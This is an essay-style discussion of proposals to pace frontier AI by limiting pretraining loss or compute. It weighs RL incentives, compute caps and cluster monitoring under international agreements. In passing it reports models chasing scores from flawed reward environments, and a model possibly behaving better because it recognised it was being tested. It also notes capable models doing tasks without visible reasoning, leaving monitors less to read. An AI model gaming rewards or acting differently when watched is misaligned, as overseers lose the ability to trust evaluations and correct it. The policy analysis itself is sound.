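Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of manipulating pretraining loss. A model could be very capable without using the letter Z, but if it gave that letter a probability of zero, its average loss would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. Auditors would notice this trick, and could look for subtler ones by reading the training code and data or by briefly training the model to bring out abilities it seems to lack. Cheating is harder to define when a developer has an honest reason to train a model to do something other than predict the next token. Davidmanheim still thinks that pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives.

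Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push effort into RL. The curve shows how strong that incentive could be. In the example with a 5% RL share, doing ten times as much RL with the same pretraining would raise total compute by 45% and the score by 6.5 points. Getting the same gain from pretraining would take about 4.5 times as much pretraining compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train.

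Kaplan thinks this shift could be dangerous as well as unhelpful. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and heavy optimisation on one badly designed reward can give a model a tendency to chase scores. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that flawed environments contributed to some of the company's recent incidents.

As evidence that strong pretraining may be safer, Kaplan compared four models that went through post-training together. An automated audit rated their misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better:

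| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Another weakness is that the comparison varies the base model, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a developer gives a fixed base model much more RL, which a loss limit would encourage.

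Models with lower loss also pose a risk because they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve along with the models.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's abilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measurements could accompany a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and its chief executive wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

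Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, accept much of the criticism but still think a loss limit would be better than nothing. They argue that the limit is incomplete because it misses RL, and that developers could add rules for RL later. But they find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for RL alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent the development that most worries them.

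They worry more about what they call overhang. If companies stop training better base models but keep finding better methods, unused improvements pile up. Someone could steal these improvements, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ends. They would therefore rather restrict the research itself. Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of compute that goes to advancing capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

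A compute cap has the same weakness as the worked example, because a better recipe gets more capability from the same compute. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a sensible correction, in which a government would set minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for published safety work, then adjust them according to measured capability. The measurements would use an index like the ECI with some private benchmarks, and outside evaluators would also test internal models. Nobody would then have to predict capability from compute very accurately.

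### Agreements that rely on monitoring compute

Such corrections are harder to make in international agreements, because some of them depend on finding every cluster that could train a dangerous model. backslashN cites Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, which would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that every cluster large enough to use them would be monitored. If most of 2026's Claude models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, smaller unmonitored clusters could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than the plan allows for. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

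Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. The Mythos and Fable models may have used more, which would be consistent with Anthropic's statement. If Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take $10^{26}$ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Both numbers are guesses, but the argument, though limited, is sound. The statement shows that some frontier models take little compute to train, but not whether the most dangerous ones do.

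The remaining margin is not large, though. At 25% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about 15 months to deliver $10^{26}$ FLOP. Another threefold gain in efficiency would cut that to 5 months. An agreement to monitor only clusters above a certain size would have to keep lowering that threshold, and faster if better methods were published. Open-weight models make monitoring harder still, since a covert project that starts from a downloaded base model needs to do only the RL.

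Compute would still limit a covert project that had to discover its own methods. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use so much of it. This is a reason for agreements to account for all of an organisation's compute, not just large training runs. Such accounting helps much less against a project that can copy methods somebody else has published or failed to protect.
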